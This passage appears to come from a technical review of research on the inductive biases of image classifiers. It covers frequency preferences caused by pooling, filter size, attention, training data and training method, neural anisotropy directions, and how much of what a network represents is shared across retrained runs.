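γ(ℓ)² = S·|m̂(ℓ)|² / ( |m̂(ℓ+M)|² + |m̂(ℓ+2M)|² + … + |m̂(ℓ+(S−1)M)|² )

S is the size of each group (here 4), M is the number of values left (here 32), and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. γ measures how much of the clue survives relative to the noise added to it. If γ is 0, Q is one half and the classifier does no better than chance. As γ grows, accuracy approaches 100%.

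For averages of four, the squared gains of the four merging waves always add up to 1. If g is the squared gain of the clue, the formula simplifies to γ² = 4g/(1 − g). At index 16, g is 0.427, so γ² is 4 × 0.427/0.573 = 2.98 and γ is 1.73. With ε = 1 and σ = 3, multiplying γ by √2/6, or 0.236, gives 0.41, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%.

| Index of the clue | Squared gain g | γ | Best possible accuracy |
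|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 100% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 4.28 | 84% |
| 16 | 0.43 | 1.73 | 66% |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 55% |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The wave with index 32 repeats every four points, so averaging any four neighbouring points gives zero and removes the clue. Results are slightly better for index 48 than for index 32, so even this simple layer does not simply favour lower frequencies.

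The theorem describes pooling applied directly to the image. In a real network, convolutional layers come before pooling and could learn to strengthen the clue or filter out the noise, so lost information is only part of the explanation.

### Uneven curvature

A clue that survives pooling may still be slow to learn. To show this, the researchers analysed a simplified network that works directly on frequencies. It multiplies each wave by a learnable gain, which stands in for a stack of convolutional layers, and then by the pooling filter's fixed gain. It then merges the waves and applies a final layer of learnable weights. The network can do equally well whichever frequency carries the clue, as long as the pooling filter does not remove that frequency completely, because it can amplify the clue and set every other learnable gain to zero.

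How quickly training finds this solution depends on the curvature of the error, which is how sharply its slope changes as the weights change. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the steepest directions limit the size of every step. Writing m(ℓ) for the pooling gain in this model, the researchers compare the average curvature due to the clue with the largest curvature due to noise:

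ζ(ℓ) = ε²·m(ℓ)² / ( σ² · largest value of m² )

If ζ is well above 1, training moves quickly towards the solution. If ζ is around 1 or lower, the noise makes the weights oscillate and progress is slow. With σ = 0.5 and the averaging filter from the table, ζ is 4 at index 0, 1.7 at index 16 and 0.4 at index 24. Slow learning is a particular problem when there is a lot of noise, because the network may fit the training labels by other means before it learns the clue.

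### Ranking directions before training

Testing one Fourier pattern after another is slow, and a network's real preferences may be for mixtures of waves. The researchers therefore looked for a way to calculate the preferences from the design alone. They considered the smallest possible task, which is to distinguish an image x from the same image with a pattern v added. The network's output changes by approximately v·g, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Averaging the square of this change over random initial weights gives

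E[ (v·g)² ] = vᵀ C v, where C = E[ g gᵀ ]

The matrix C is the covariance of the input gradients. By Markov's inequality, the share of random networks whose squared response to v is at least η is at most vᵀCv/η. If vᵀCv is small, few networks start out with a strong response to v, so the researchers expect v to be harder to learn. This argument is a heuristic, because an upper bound cannot guarantee that v is easy to learn when vᵀCv is large.

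The calculation needs no training images or labels:

1. Draw random initial weights for the design.
2. Compute the gradient of the output at one fixed input.
3. Repeat this for many sets of random weights.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance, and rank them by eigenvalue, largest first.

The eigenvectors are patterns at right angles to one another, and together they can represent any image. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, give an example that is small enough to work out by hand. An image has three pixels, and the network slides one filter with weights a and b across it and averages the two results:

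f(x) = ½·[ (a·x₁ + b·x₂) + (a·x₂ + b·x₃) ]

The gradient is ½·(a, a + b, b). If a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and equal variance, C is proportional to a matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

| Direction | Relative eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 |

This design favors the smooth bump (1, 2, 1). It cannot learn to respond to the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1), because the two filter results cancel for all values of a and b.

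Another method measures how much the network's response to a pattern changes when its weights change, which is closer to what learning involves. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that, for most networks, this method gave very similar directions but was less numerically stable. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) later gave it a firmer theoretical basis in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* They approximated a network by a model that is linear in its weights, which is reasonable for small changes from the initial weights, and used it to derive how easily a network should learn to classify images by a single pattern. Real convolutional networks did better on the patterns that the approximation ranked as easier. These networks were also considerably more accurate than the approximation, so it predicts the order of difficulty better than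 it predicts accuracy.

In the original calculation, the researchers estimated each gradient by raising and lowering each pixel by 100 units, because ordinary gradients did not give meaningful results. Their directions may therefore describe a network's broad behaviour better than its response to tiny changes, which is a weakness for studying imperceptible patterns. Movahedi and colleagues got more accurate results with inputs very close to zero by replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function, which suggests that the difficulty was mainly numerical.

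### A signature of each design

The preferred directions differ between networks. In ResNet-18 they are mixtures of waves at regularly spaced frequencies, and in DenseNet-121 they do not run in order from low to high frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore describe the directions as a signature of an architecture.

To check whether the ranking predicts learning, they repeated the single-clue experiment using the calculated directions as v. The convolutional networks' accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last, which had not happened when they ordered the datasets by frequency. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on ImageNet, had the strongest directional bias. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 units generalised perfectly in every direction.

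A low rank usually means that a pattern needs more data. Given enough training images, ResNet-18 generalised perfectly wherever the clue lay.

Movahedi and colleagues prove that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections have no preferred directions at initialisation. For convolutional networks, the proof ignores the edges of the image, where fewer filter positions cover each pixel. Convolution alone therefore does not create the preferences. The proof fits the earlier result that accuracy evened out without pooling. ResNet and DenseNet still had their skip connections in that experiment, so pooling was probably the more important cause in those networks.

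### Clues planted in photographs

Artificial noise is very different from photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also planted clues in CIFAR-10. They replaced each training image's value along one preferred direction with +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the image's class. Each direction can mark two classes, so ten classes need five directions. One pattern gives only three, one per color channel, so they used two patterns adjacent in the ranking. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images and tested it on unaltered ones, where the clues were useless.

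Test accuracy was very low when the clue lay along the first directions, because the network had relied on the clue and ignored most of what distinguishes the classes in real photographs. The network classified ordinary photographs almost as well as usual when the clue lay along the last directions. The clue was equally strong in every case, so its direction determined whether the network used it.

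A total strength of 0.05, spread over 1,024 pixels, is less than 0.002 per pixel. But the procedure also erased whatever the photograph already contained along that direction. For a low-frequency pattern, removing this content can change the image much more than adding the clue does.

*A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by leaving the photographs intact and adding the clue in a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue. It grouped the first five CIFAR-10 categories into one class and the last five into another. A network could get every answer right using only a weighted sum of the fourth channel's pixels, or it could learn the harder task of recognising the photographs.

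A fully connected network always used the fourth channel. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it only when the clue lay along one of their first directions, and otherwise relied on the photographs, even though this made them less accurate. The results are averages over three training runs. The researchers chose the noise levels to produce a clear switch between the two behaviours, so the experiment shows that the switch can happen but not how often it would in practice.

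In their other test on CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each image's values along the preferred directions. For example, an image with a value of 5 along the first direction and 0.1 along the last would then have 0.1 along the first and 5 along the last. They reversed both the training and the test images, which lost no information because reversing an image again restores the original. Networks trained on either version made almost no errors on their training images, but those trained on reversed images were much less accurate on the test set.

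The researchers conclude that the directions successful architectures learn easily suit ordinary photographs. That is plausible, but reversing the images also scrambles the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which would harm a convolutional network regardless of which directions it learns easily. Comparing the reversal with a random rotation of the same data would help separate the two effects.

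Movahedi and colleagues took the directions that a design favours least, chose those along which CIFAR-10 images vary most, and removed them from the images. This lowered accuracy less than removing random directions that accounted for a similar amount of the variation. They also trained a ResNet-18 on half of the training images. It reached 73.2% accuracy when they discarded the images least aligned with its preferred directions, and 71.8% when they discarded images at random. The preferences therefore have some effect on learning from real photographs, but using them to choose training images improved accuracy only slightly.

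### Transformers, curved boundaries and training

The original study covered only convolutional and fully connected networks, and most of its tests used classes that a weighted sum of pixels could separate. Movahedi and colleagues extended the method to vision transformers and to more complicated rules. They labelled each CIFAR-10 image according to its value along one direction, or the square or sine of that value. LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer all did worse when the label depended on a direction they favoured less. Accuracy fell earlier in the ranking from most to least favoured direction when the rule was more complicated.

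In another example, the two classes formed concentric circles in a plane within the space of all images. A fully connected network can easily learn to separate them in any plane, but ResNet-18 rarely learned to when the plane was chosen at random.

They also studied what happens to the preferences during training. If C is the covariance of the gradients at initialisation and D describes how the training images vary, they conjecture that C changes in proportion to

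C · D · C

The data influence the network only through C. So if the initial network hardly responds to a direction, its sensitivity along that direction will change very slowly, even if the training images vary a lot along it. Movahedi and colleagues prove versions of this only for simple networks with one hidden layer, but in larger networks trained on photographs of animals and other objects, C moved towards C·D·C early in training.

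The initial preferences can weaken during training. ResNet-18 was slow to fit random labels when the images varied mainly along unfavoured directions, but it fitted them more easily with larger training sets, which also meant more training steps. The difficulty returned when the number of steps was held constant, which suggests that long training can move a network far enough from its initial weights to overcome this difficulty. On new test images, however, the preferences remained even at high learning rates.

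A version of the method also works for image generators, but the ranking is reversed. In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025) computed the covariance of diffusion models' outputs over random initial weights and found that the directions with the smallest eigenvalues were easier to model. One widely used convolutional design had trouble with low-frequency patterns. Whether a network prefers low frequencies therefore depends on the task as well as the design.

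### Preferences and imperceptible features

These experiments are good evidence for a limited form of claim 3. In artificial data, a researcher can predict from a network's design alone which patterns it will learn easily. But a pattern that is easy to learn isn't necessarily imperceptible or useful. None of the studies tested whether people could see or use these patterns, and some of the patterns have low frequencies, which help form the visible outlines of objects. The planted clues were useful for classification only because the researchers had made them predict the class.

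The method also provides little evidence about claim 4, because it averages over initialisations. In the three-pixel example, a network that starts with a = 1 and b = 1 responds to the pattern (1, 2, 1) but not to (−1, 0, 1). One that starts with a = 1 and b = −1 does the opposite. Both have the same design, so the method gives them the same ranking. The difference between them need not last. Changing a or b has the same effect on the output whatever their current values, so both networks can learn the same patterns equally easily. Larger networks do not have this property, and retraining them is the only way to find out how much of the initial difference survives.

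Networks with different architectural preferences could also learn similar features when they train on the same photographs. Suppose one design has sensitivities of 1 and 0.5 along two directions, a second design has 0.5 and 1, and the images have 100 times as much variance along the first direction as along the second. The product C·D·C, where C contains the sensitivities and D the relative variances, is then 100 and 0.25 for the first design, and 25 and 1 for the second. Although the designs prefer different directions before training, the first direction accounts for more than 99% of the total for the first design and 96% for the second, so both networks would initially adapt almost entirely to the same pattern.

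## Filter size, attention and training data as causes of frequency preference

Frequency is the easiest feature to use for testing whether training images outweigh an architecture's initial preferences, because researchers have measured networks' sensitivity to it across many architectures, datasets and training methods. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small filters bias convolutional networks towards high frequencies. The main rival explanation is that networks use whichever frequencies are informative in their training images.

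### Why a small filter cannot be selective

The argument about filters rests on the uncertainty principle. A pattern confined to a small region of space cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. The table illustrates this with a ring of eight pixels, on which a wave can complete between 0 and 4 cycles. It shows how a filter's total squared gain divides between low and high frequencies when it adds up one, two, four or all eight neighbouring pixels.

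| Filter | 0 or 1 cycle | 2 to 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| (1, 1) | 67.7% | 32.3% |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Eight 1s | 100% | 0% |

No other choice of weights for two neighbouring pixels would bring the high-frequency share below 32.3%. A wide filter's response to frequency can vary more. With eight equal weights it does not respond to any wave, and with eight weights alternating between 1 and −1 it responds only to the fastest one.

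The principle limits small filters at both ends of the frequency range. The filter (1, −1) responds more strongly to high frequencies, but 7.3% of its squared gain is still at 0 or 1 cycle. The principle therefore predicts a broad response. This is a shift towards high frequencies only if the network would otherwise have relied mostly on low ones, which is plausible for photographs because most of their content is low-frequency.

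Ortega Caro and colleagues extend the argument to linear networks with several layers, but their proof uses an inequality that does not hold in general. Under it, the low-frequency share of two combined filters cannot exceed the product of their separate shares. Two copies of the filter (1, 1), each with a share of 67.7%, would then have a combined share of at most 46%. But they combine into (1, 2, 1), which has a share of 82%. Stacking small filters creates a wider filter, which can be more selective. The argument for deep networks therefore depends on experiments.

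### Four kinds of layer

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of hidden layer: fully connected, ordinary convolutional, full-width convolutional and locally connected. An ordinary convolutional layer uses small filters, while a full-width one slides a filter as large as the image. A locally connected layer also uses small filters but learns a different one for each position.

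The researchers hid a class-specific signal in both the training and test images to see which frequencies each network learned to use. In one experiment, they scattered it over a random 20% of the frequencies. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs for linear networks and networks with activation functions.

| Hidden layers | Linear, no signal | Linear, with signal | Non-linear, no signal | Non-linear, with signal |
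|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40.8% | 53.3% | 48.5% | 59.6% |
| Full-width convolution | 41.8% | 70.3% | 52.4% | 79.5% |
| Local convolution | 41.8% | 97.3% | 56.7% | 98.8% |

Each linear network scores a class with a weighted sum of pixel values, regardless of how its layers are arranged. All of them could in principle have used the signal, so the differences come from which solutions training reaches easily.

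In another experiment, the signal occupied a single frequency band. These are the results for linear networks with three hidden layers, which score roughly 40% without a signal.

| Hidden layers | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Local convolution | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

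The researchers made the signal much weaker in the higher bands, where photographs have less content, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Local convolution is far ahead in the middle and high bands, but with one hidden layer it reached only 53.6% in the high band, so depth matters too. The locally connected network is also a problem for the explanation, because its filters are just as small and the uncertainty principle applies to them equally, yet it used the signal much less. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that a network needs both small filters and the same filter at every position.

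Their more direct test of filter size used greyscale CIFAR-10 images and filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide. Networks with larger filters had a smaller high-frequency share in their trained weights, and this trend was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

The published version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), compares adversarial perturbations on five datasets. Networks with local convolutions had higher-frequency perturbations than those with full-width ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photographs of SVHN. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, did not follow this pattern. The researchers attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information in those two datasets, which would mean that the effect of small filters depends on the training data.

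Perturbations are also an imperfect guide to what a network has learned. In theory, the most effective perturbation of a linear network is proportional to its weights. But in the 2020 experiments, the rank correlations between their spectra were only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for non-linear ones.

### What attention does to frequencies

Vision transformers have almost no convolutions, so they should have less of this bias. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. Perturbations against all three transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet. Smaller patches shifted the energy toward higher frequencies, as smaller filters do.

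A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a convolution with a stride of one patch. Giving each patch its own weights moved the perturbations to still lower frequencies. These differences did not make the transformers safer, since attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of pictures for every transformer and on 100% for the ResNet-18.

Attention may also favour low frequencies. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that the matrix of attention weights always acts as a low-pass filter, which weakens rapid variation relative to the average. Each output is a weighted average of all the patches, with positive weights. If two patches have the values 1 and −1, and each output weights its own patch by 0.7 and the other by 0.3, the outputs are 0.4 and −0.4, so the difference shrinks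 by more than half. If both values were 1, both outputs would also be 1.

However, the theorem concerns variation between patches, not between pixels. A checkerboard that alternates at every pixel is identical in every 16-pixel patch, so the first layer adds the same values to every patch. Averaging across patches leaves these values unchanged, so the finest pattern an image can contain could pass through attention at full strength.

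Measurements on trained networks partly support the contrast. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, trained ResNets and transformers with the same kind of data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), which removes one common confounder. They trained both from scratch. Attention layers nearly always reduced the high-frequency part of the activations, except early in the network, where they increased it. The layers between the attention layers amplified it, as convolutions do in a ResNet. High-frequency random noise hurt the ResNet's accuracy most, and low-frequency noise hurt the transformer's most.

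Hybrid designs also fit the pattern. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) tested networks on filtered photographs. A standard transformer, ViT-B, did better than a ResNet on low frequencies and worse on high frequencies. Three transformers that use convolution-like operations or process images at several scales matched ViT-B on low frequencies and did better than it on high frequencies.

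### Changing the images and keeping the design

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) provide the strongest evidence for the rival explanation in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured a network's margin, the size of the smallest change that flips its answer using only a chosen set of patterns. A small margin means the network is sensitive to those patterns.

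The first experiment used artificial data like those in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, in which only one of 100 directions predicted the label. For a fully connected network, the median margin, or smallest change needed to alter the prediction, was 2.5 along that direction. When the change had to avoid that direction, the median rose to 12.4, even though the other 99 directions were all available. The network had become sensitive mainly to the direction that predicted the label.

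For real images, the researchers measured margins in successive frequency bands. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while margins on CIFAR-10 were more even. They then reversed the order of the images' frequencies, so that broad shading became fine texture and vice versa, and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. The architecture had not changed, so the data must have caused this.

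The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the architecture may also have an effect. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, the same group had found that a comparable reordering of CIFAR-10 made networks much less accurate. Both results are consistent with the images largely determining which features a network uses and the architecture affecting how well it learns from them.

Another test removed the upper half of the frequencies in each direction from the CIFAR-10 training images. A DenseNet-121 trained on these smoothed images lost its sensitivity to high frequencies but still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, only about three percentage points less than usual. A network trained on the original images classified just 27.5% of smoothed images correctly. Ordinary training had therefore made it depend on high frequencies, even though a network trained without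 them was nearly as accurate on the original images.

### Changing the training method

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) kept the architecture and dataset fixed and changed the training. Like Tsuzuku and Sato, they added one wave at a time to test images. They plotted each wave's error rate on a heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges.

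On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet with ordinary training made many errors when images were perturbed at all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random noise to the training images, or training adversarially, made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. The same trade-off appeared with common types of image damage. Both methods made the network more robust to shot noise, which contains a lot of high-frequency variation, and less robust to fog, which mostly alters low frequencies.

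| Training | Undamaged images | Shot noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| With random noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 72.6% |

On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also describe an ordinary ResNet-50 as sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Their ImageNet map covers only waves of up to 31 cycles across the picture in each direction, out of a possible 112, so many of the frequencies that look high on it are low or middling in the full range. This may explain why their description seems to conflict with the large high-frequency margins in *Hold me tight!*.

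Two disturbances with the same average frequency content can affect a network very differently, so frequency does not fully explain how these networks behave. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

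Krishnamachari and colleagues compared all three causes with a single measure. They took the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels and applied a Fourier transform, which converts it into the error's response to each wave. They then grouped the waves into rings of similar frequency:

P(k) = (sum of squared responses to waves in ring k) / (sum of squared responses to all waves)

The total leaves out the uniform pattern. Because P(k) is a share of this total, it describes where a network is most sensitive, not how sensitive it is overall.

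In ResNet-50, sensitivity peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, in the middle on ImageNet and at low frequencies on SVHN. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on all three. Differences between architectures were less regular. On ImageNet, many popular convolutional networks had similar profiles, but Inception v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies. The vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, the opposite of what Park and Kim's noise test would suggest. One possible reason is that a transformer could respond weakly to small changes of every kind and still have a large share of its response at high frequencies.

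They also showed that a network's architecture does little to fix which frequencies it relies on. By adding a penalty to the training error for sensitivity outside a chosen band, they moved a network's peak sensitivity to low, middle or high frequencies. A ResNet-50 trained to rely on low frequencies classified 78.3% of heavily smoothed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary one, but it was less accurate on unaltered images (87.1% compared with 94.9%). Small filters evidently do not prevent a network from relying on low frequencies.

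### Whether the contrast holds in newer models

Many comparisons of convolution with attention use ready-made models that also differ in size and training data. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, notes that early claims about transformers' robustness were often based on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, found a case in which the training method seems to matter more than the architecture. They attacked ImageNet models by changing pixels directly or by shifting the phase of the waves that make up an image, which moves their light and dark bands. The pixel attack worked best on ResNets. The phase attack, which mostly altered low frequencies in transformers, worked best on ViT and on Swin, a transformer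 that applies attention within small windows. But DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly to copy a convolutional network's answers, behaved more like a ResNet. A version trained without the copying was again more vulnerable to the phase attack.

On ResNet-50, a phase attack confined to high frequencies did better than one free to use every frequency. This could not have happened if the search had found the strongest perturbation each time, so the ranking of attacks may partly reflect how easy each one was to optimise.

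The more recent *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) supports the contrast on small images. Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from adversarial images, then gradually restored them. With only the lowest frequencies present, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified adversarial images as accurately as ordinary ones. As more frequencies were restored, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero when the middle and high frequencies returned. For ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on adversarial images than on ordinary ones at low frequencies, and it also ended at zero.

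This difference is hard to attribute to attention for two reasons. First, ViT-B normally takes images 224 pixels wide, and enlarging a 32-pixel picture to that size moves all its original detail into the lowest seventh of the frequencies. If the researchers enlarged the pictures, that alone might have produced some of the difference. Second, they found that adversarially trained convolutional networks were vulnerable at low and middle frequencies, much as the transformers were.

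Training can also affect which frequencies a transformer relies on. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ViT-B/16 models, both trained on ImageNet without labels. The model trained by contrastive learning relied mainly on low frequencies, while the one trained to fill in missing patches relied more on high frequencies and lost more accuracy when high-frequency noise was added. ResNets also rely more on high frequencies than transformers do, but here both models have the same architecture.

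Measurements on large vision-language models are less informative about architecture. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models are most sensitive to certain frequencies, and that noise at those frequencies harms accuracy more than equally strong noise at other frequencies. Like the frequency-limited attacks in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, this test does not isolate the effect of attention.

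### How much each cause explains

No study divides the variation in frequency preference among architecture, data and training, and the studies' measures are too different to combine. Controlled comparisons still allow a rough ranking. With the architecture fixed, changing either the dataset or the training method moved the peak from one end of the frequency range to the other. Differences among trained convolutional architectures were mostly smaller. Whether convolution or attention leads to a preference for higher frequencies depends on how researchers measure it. The largest effect of architecture alone, the jump from about 41% to 98.5%, occurred in small linear networks with a planted signal.

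To separate the causes, researchers would have to train several architectures on several datasets with several training methods, repeat each combination, and measure frequency preference the same way in every run. They would also have to vary patch size, filter size and depth independently, because an off-the-shelf transformer usually differs from an off-the-shelf ResNet in all three as well as in attention.

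Even a complete study of this kind would leave much of the hypothesis about model-specific features untested. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 independent wave patterns in each colour channel, but the measure used by Krishnamachari and colleagues summarises a network's sensitivity in about 22 numbers, one for each ring of frequencies. Two training runs of the same design could match on all 22 and still rely on different combinations of patterns within each ring.

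## What changes when a network is retrained from a different random start

To find run-specific features, researchers have to train the same network design repeatedly and compare the runs in more detail than frequency preferences provide. Most training programs also shuffle the images differently in each run, so the runs usually differ in more than their starting weights.

### Predicting one network from another

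The largest comparison of this kind is *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025). Chen and Bonner recorded how the layers of many networks responded to 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes, keeping only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture. They then used principal component analysis, which describes a layer's activations by a set of perpendicular directions, or "dimensions", ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept all the dimensions, including those along which the activations hardly vary.

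A dimension's universality score measures how well other networks can predict it. Using a further 872 photographs, Chen and Bonner looked for the weighted sum of a second network's activations that best matched the dimension's values. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the photographs, tested them on the remaining fifth, and rotated the fifths so that each served once as the test. The average correlation between predicted and actual values is r. They repeated this with every other network in the set and took the median:

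universality = median( r₁, r₂, …, r_m )

The brain-similarity score uses the same procedure with people in place of networks. Eight people had viewed the same 872 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Chen and Bonner predicted each dimension from the activity in each person's visual cortex and averaged the correlations across all eight.

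The comparison covered four sets of networks. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity, first as measured and then after controlling for each dimension's position when dimensions are ordered by variation.

| Networks | What differs within the set | Dimensions | Correlation | After allowing for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s trained on Tiny-ImageNet | Initialisation | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
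| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Initialisation | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all three sets of trained networks, most dimensions had a universality score near 0, and a small group scored close to 1. The networks in the first set had the same architecture, task and training images, so their low-scoring dimensions are specific to individual training runs. This is the clearest evidence that retraining changes a large part of what a network represents.

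The scores followed much the same pattern when the architecture or the task varied. However, the sets of networks are not closely matched, so this similarity does not show whether a new architecture changes much beyond what a new initialisation would change. The first set was trained on fewer images than the second, and each architecture in the second set appeared only once, so its networks also differed in initialisation.

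The median also hides features shared within one family of architectures. With 19 architectures, each dimension has 18 possible predictors. If eight of them reproduce a dimension perfectly and the other ten not at all, its median score is 0. A feature common to every transformer could therefore look specific to one network if most of the set were convolutional.

### What the shared dimensions respond to

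Chen and Bonner found that almost all the dimensions that fMRI predicted well were also universal, meaning that other networks predicted them well too. When they reduced each network to its ten most universal dimensions, or even its five, its overall similarity to the visual cortex did not fall, and on average it rose slightly. Part of the relationship between universality and brain similarity arises because dimensions that vary a lot are easier to predict from anything. Controlling for this roughly halved the correlations in the trained sets but did not remove them.

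Networks can share a dimension without it resembling human vision. Untrained networks also share dimensions, because even random filters pick up regular patterns in photographs, such as a gradual change from light to dark across the picture. These dimensions matched the brain much less well than the shared dimensions of trained networks. The correlation of 0.84 in the table is consistent with this, because it compares only the order of the scores, and untrained networks' brain-similarity scores were all low.

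Chen and Bonner also tested whether the shared dimensions relate to meaning. They took the 100 most universal dimensions from the second-to-last layers of the nine ResNet-50s, measured how similar the photographs were on these dimensions, and compared this with the similarity of captions written by people. The correlation was 0.37, against 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks. This supports claim 5, that semantic features are largely shared, for networks trained on quite different tasks, such as naming objects and solving jigsaw puzzles.

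### From peculiar to imperceptible

Even if only the shared dimensions resemble human vision, the dimensions peculiar to one network are the hypothesis's imperceptible features only if the network uses them to classify and people can't see what these dimensions respond to. The scores don't show whether either condition holds.

Many of the dimensions peculiar to one run may have no effect on the network's answers. Chen and Bonner suggest that some could be left over from the initialisation, largely unchanged by training. For example, a filter might start with random weights that respond to an arbitrary mixture of edges, and the final layer might learn to give its output a weight of almost zero. The filter would still respond differently to different photographs, so it would contribute a dimension that no other run has, but deleting it would leave every answer the same.

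The number of dimensions suggests that leftovers from the random start are not the whole explanation. The untrained ResNet-18s had about 470 dimensions each, and the trained ones had about 1,830. Chen and Bonner (2024), in the preprint of *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, explain that the activations of untrained networks vary in fewer independent ways. Most of a trained network's dimensions were therefore absent, or too weak to count, before training. But training could strengthen an arbitrary response without making it useful for classification.

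The method can also produce a low universality score. Each fit used about 700 photographs to set the weights for at least 1,800 filters, so a faint dimension could be hard to predict even if the second network contained it. Chen and Bonner got a similar pattern with two other matching methods, including one that paired each dimension with the single most similar filter. But those checks used the same 872 photographs, so a larger collection might still reveal more sharing.

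Brain similarity is only a stand-in for what people perceive. An fMRI scan averages the activity of many neurons in each small block of tissue, so people may see differences that the scan does not capture. The visual cortex could also respond to a pattern that a person never notices. Correcting for how consistent the scans were between people left the results much the same, but this correction only addresses noise and cannot restore detail that the scanner never recorded.

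Mahner and colleagues used the more direct method of asking people to judge features from their 162 vision models. They reduced each model's second-to-last layer to 50 dimensions and chose 1,059 representative dimensions from across the models. Online workers looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and labelled it "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither". They labelled 78% of the least shared dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most shared. "Semantic" and "both" together made up 80% of the labels for the most shared dimensions. The proportion labelled "visual", for things like colour and texture, was about the same at every level of sharing.

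This is better evidence than the brain scans for the contrast in the hypothesis, but it has a similar gap. "Neither" means that the workers saw nothing the top images had in common. The dimension could have responded either to a faint pattern or to several unrelated visible things, such as wheels and feathers, as the superposition account would predict. The workers also saw what the top images had in common for some peculiar dimensions, and it was usually a visual property rather than a kind of object.

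Two other measurements by Mahner and colleagues make it unlikely that the peculiar dimensions are meaningless. Removing a peculiar dimension worsened their description of which images a model treats as similar about as much as removing a shared one did. They also tested how well the dimensions predicted which of three objects people had picked as the odd one out, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The more shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the more peculiar half 37%, so even the peculiar half contains something that people use.

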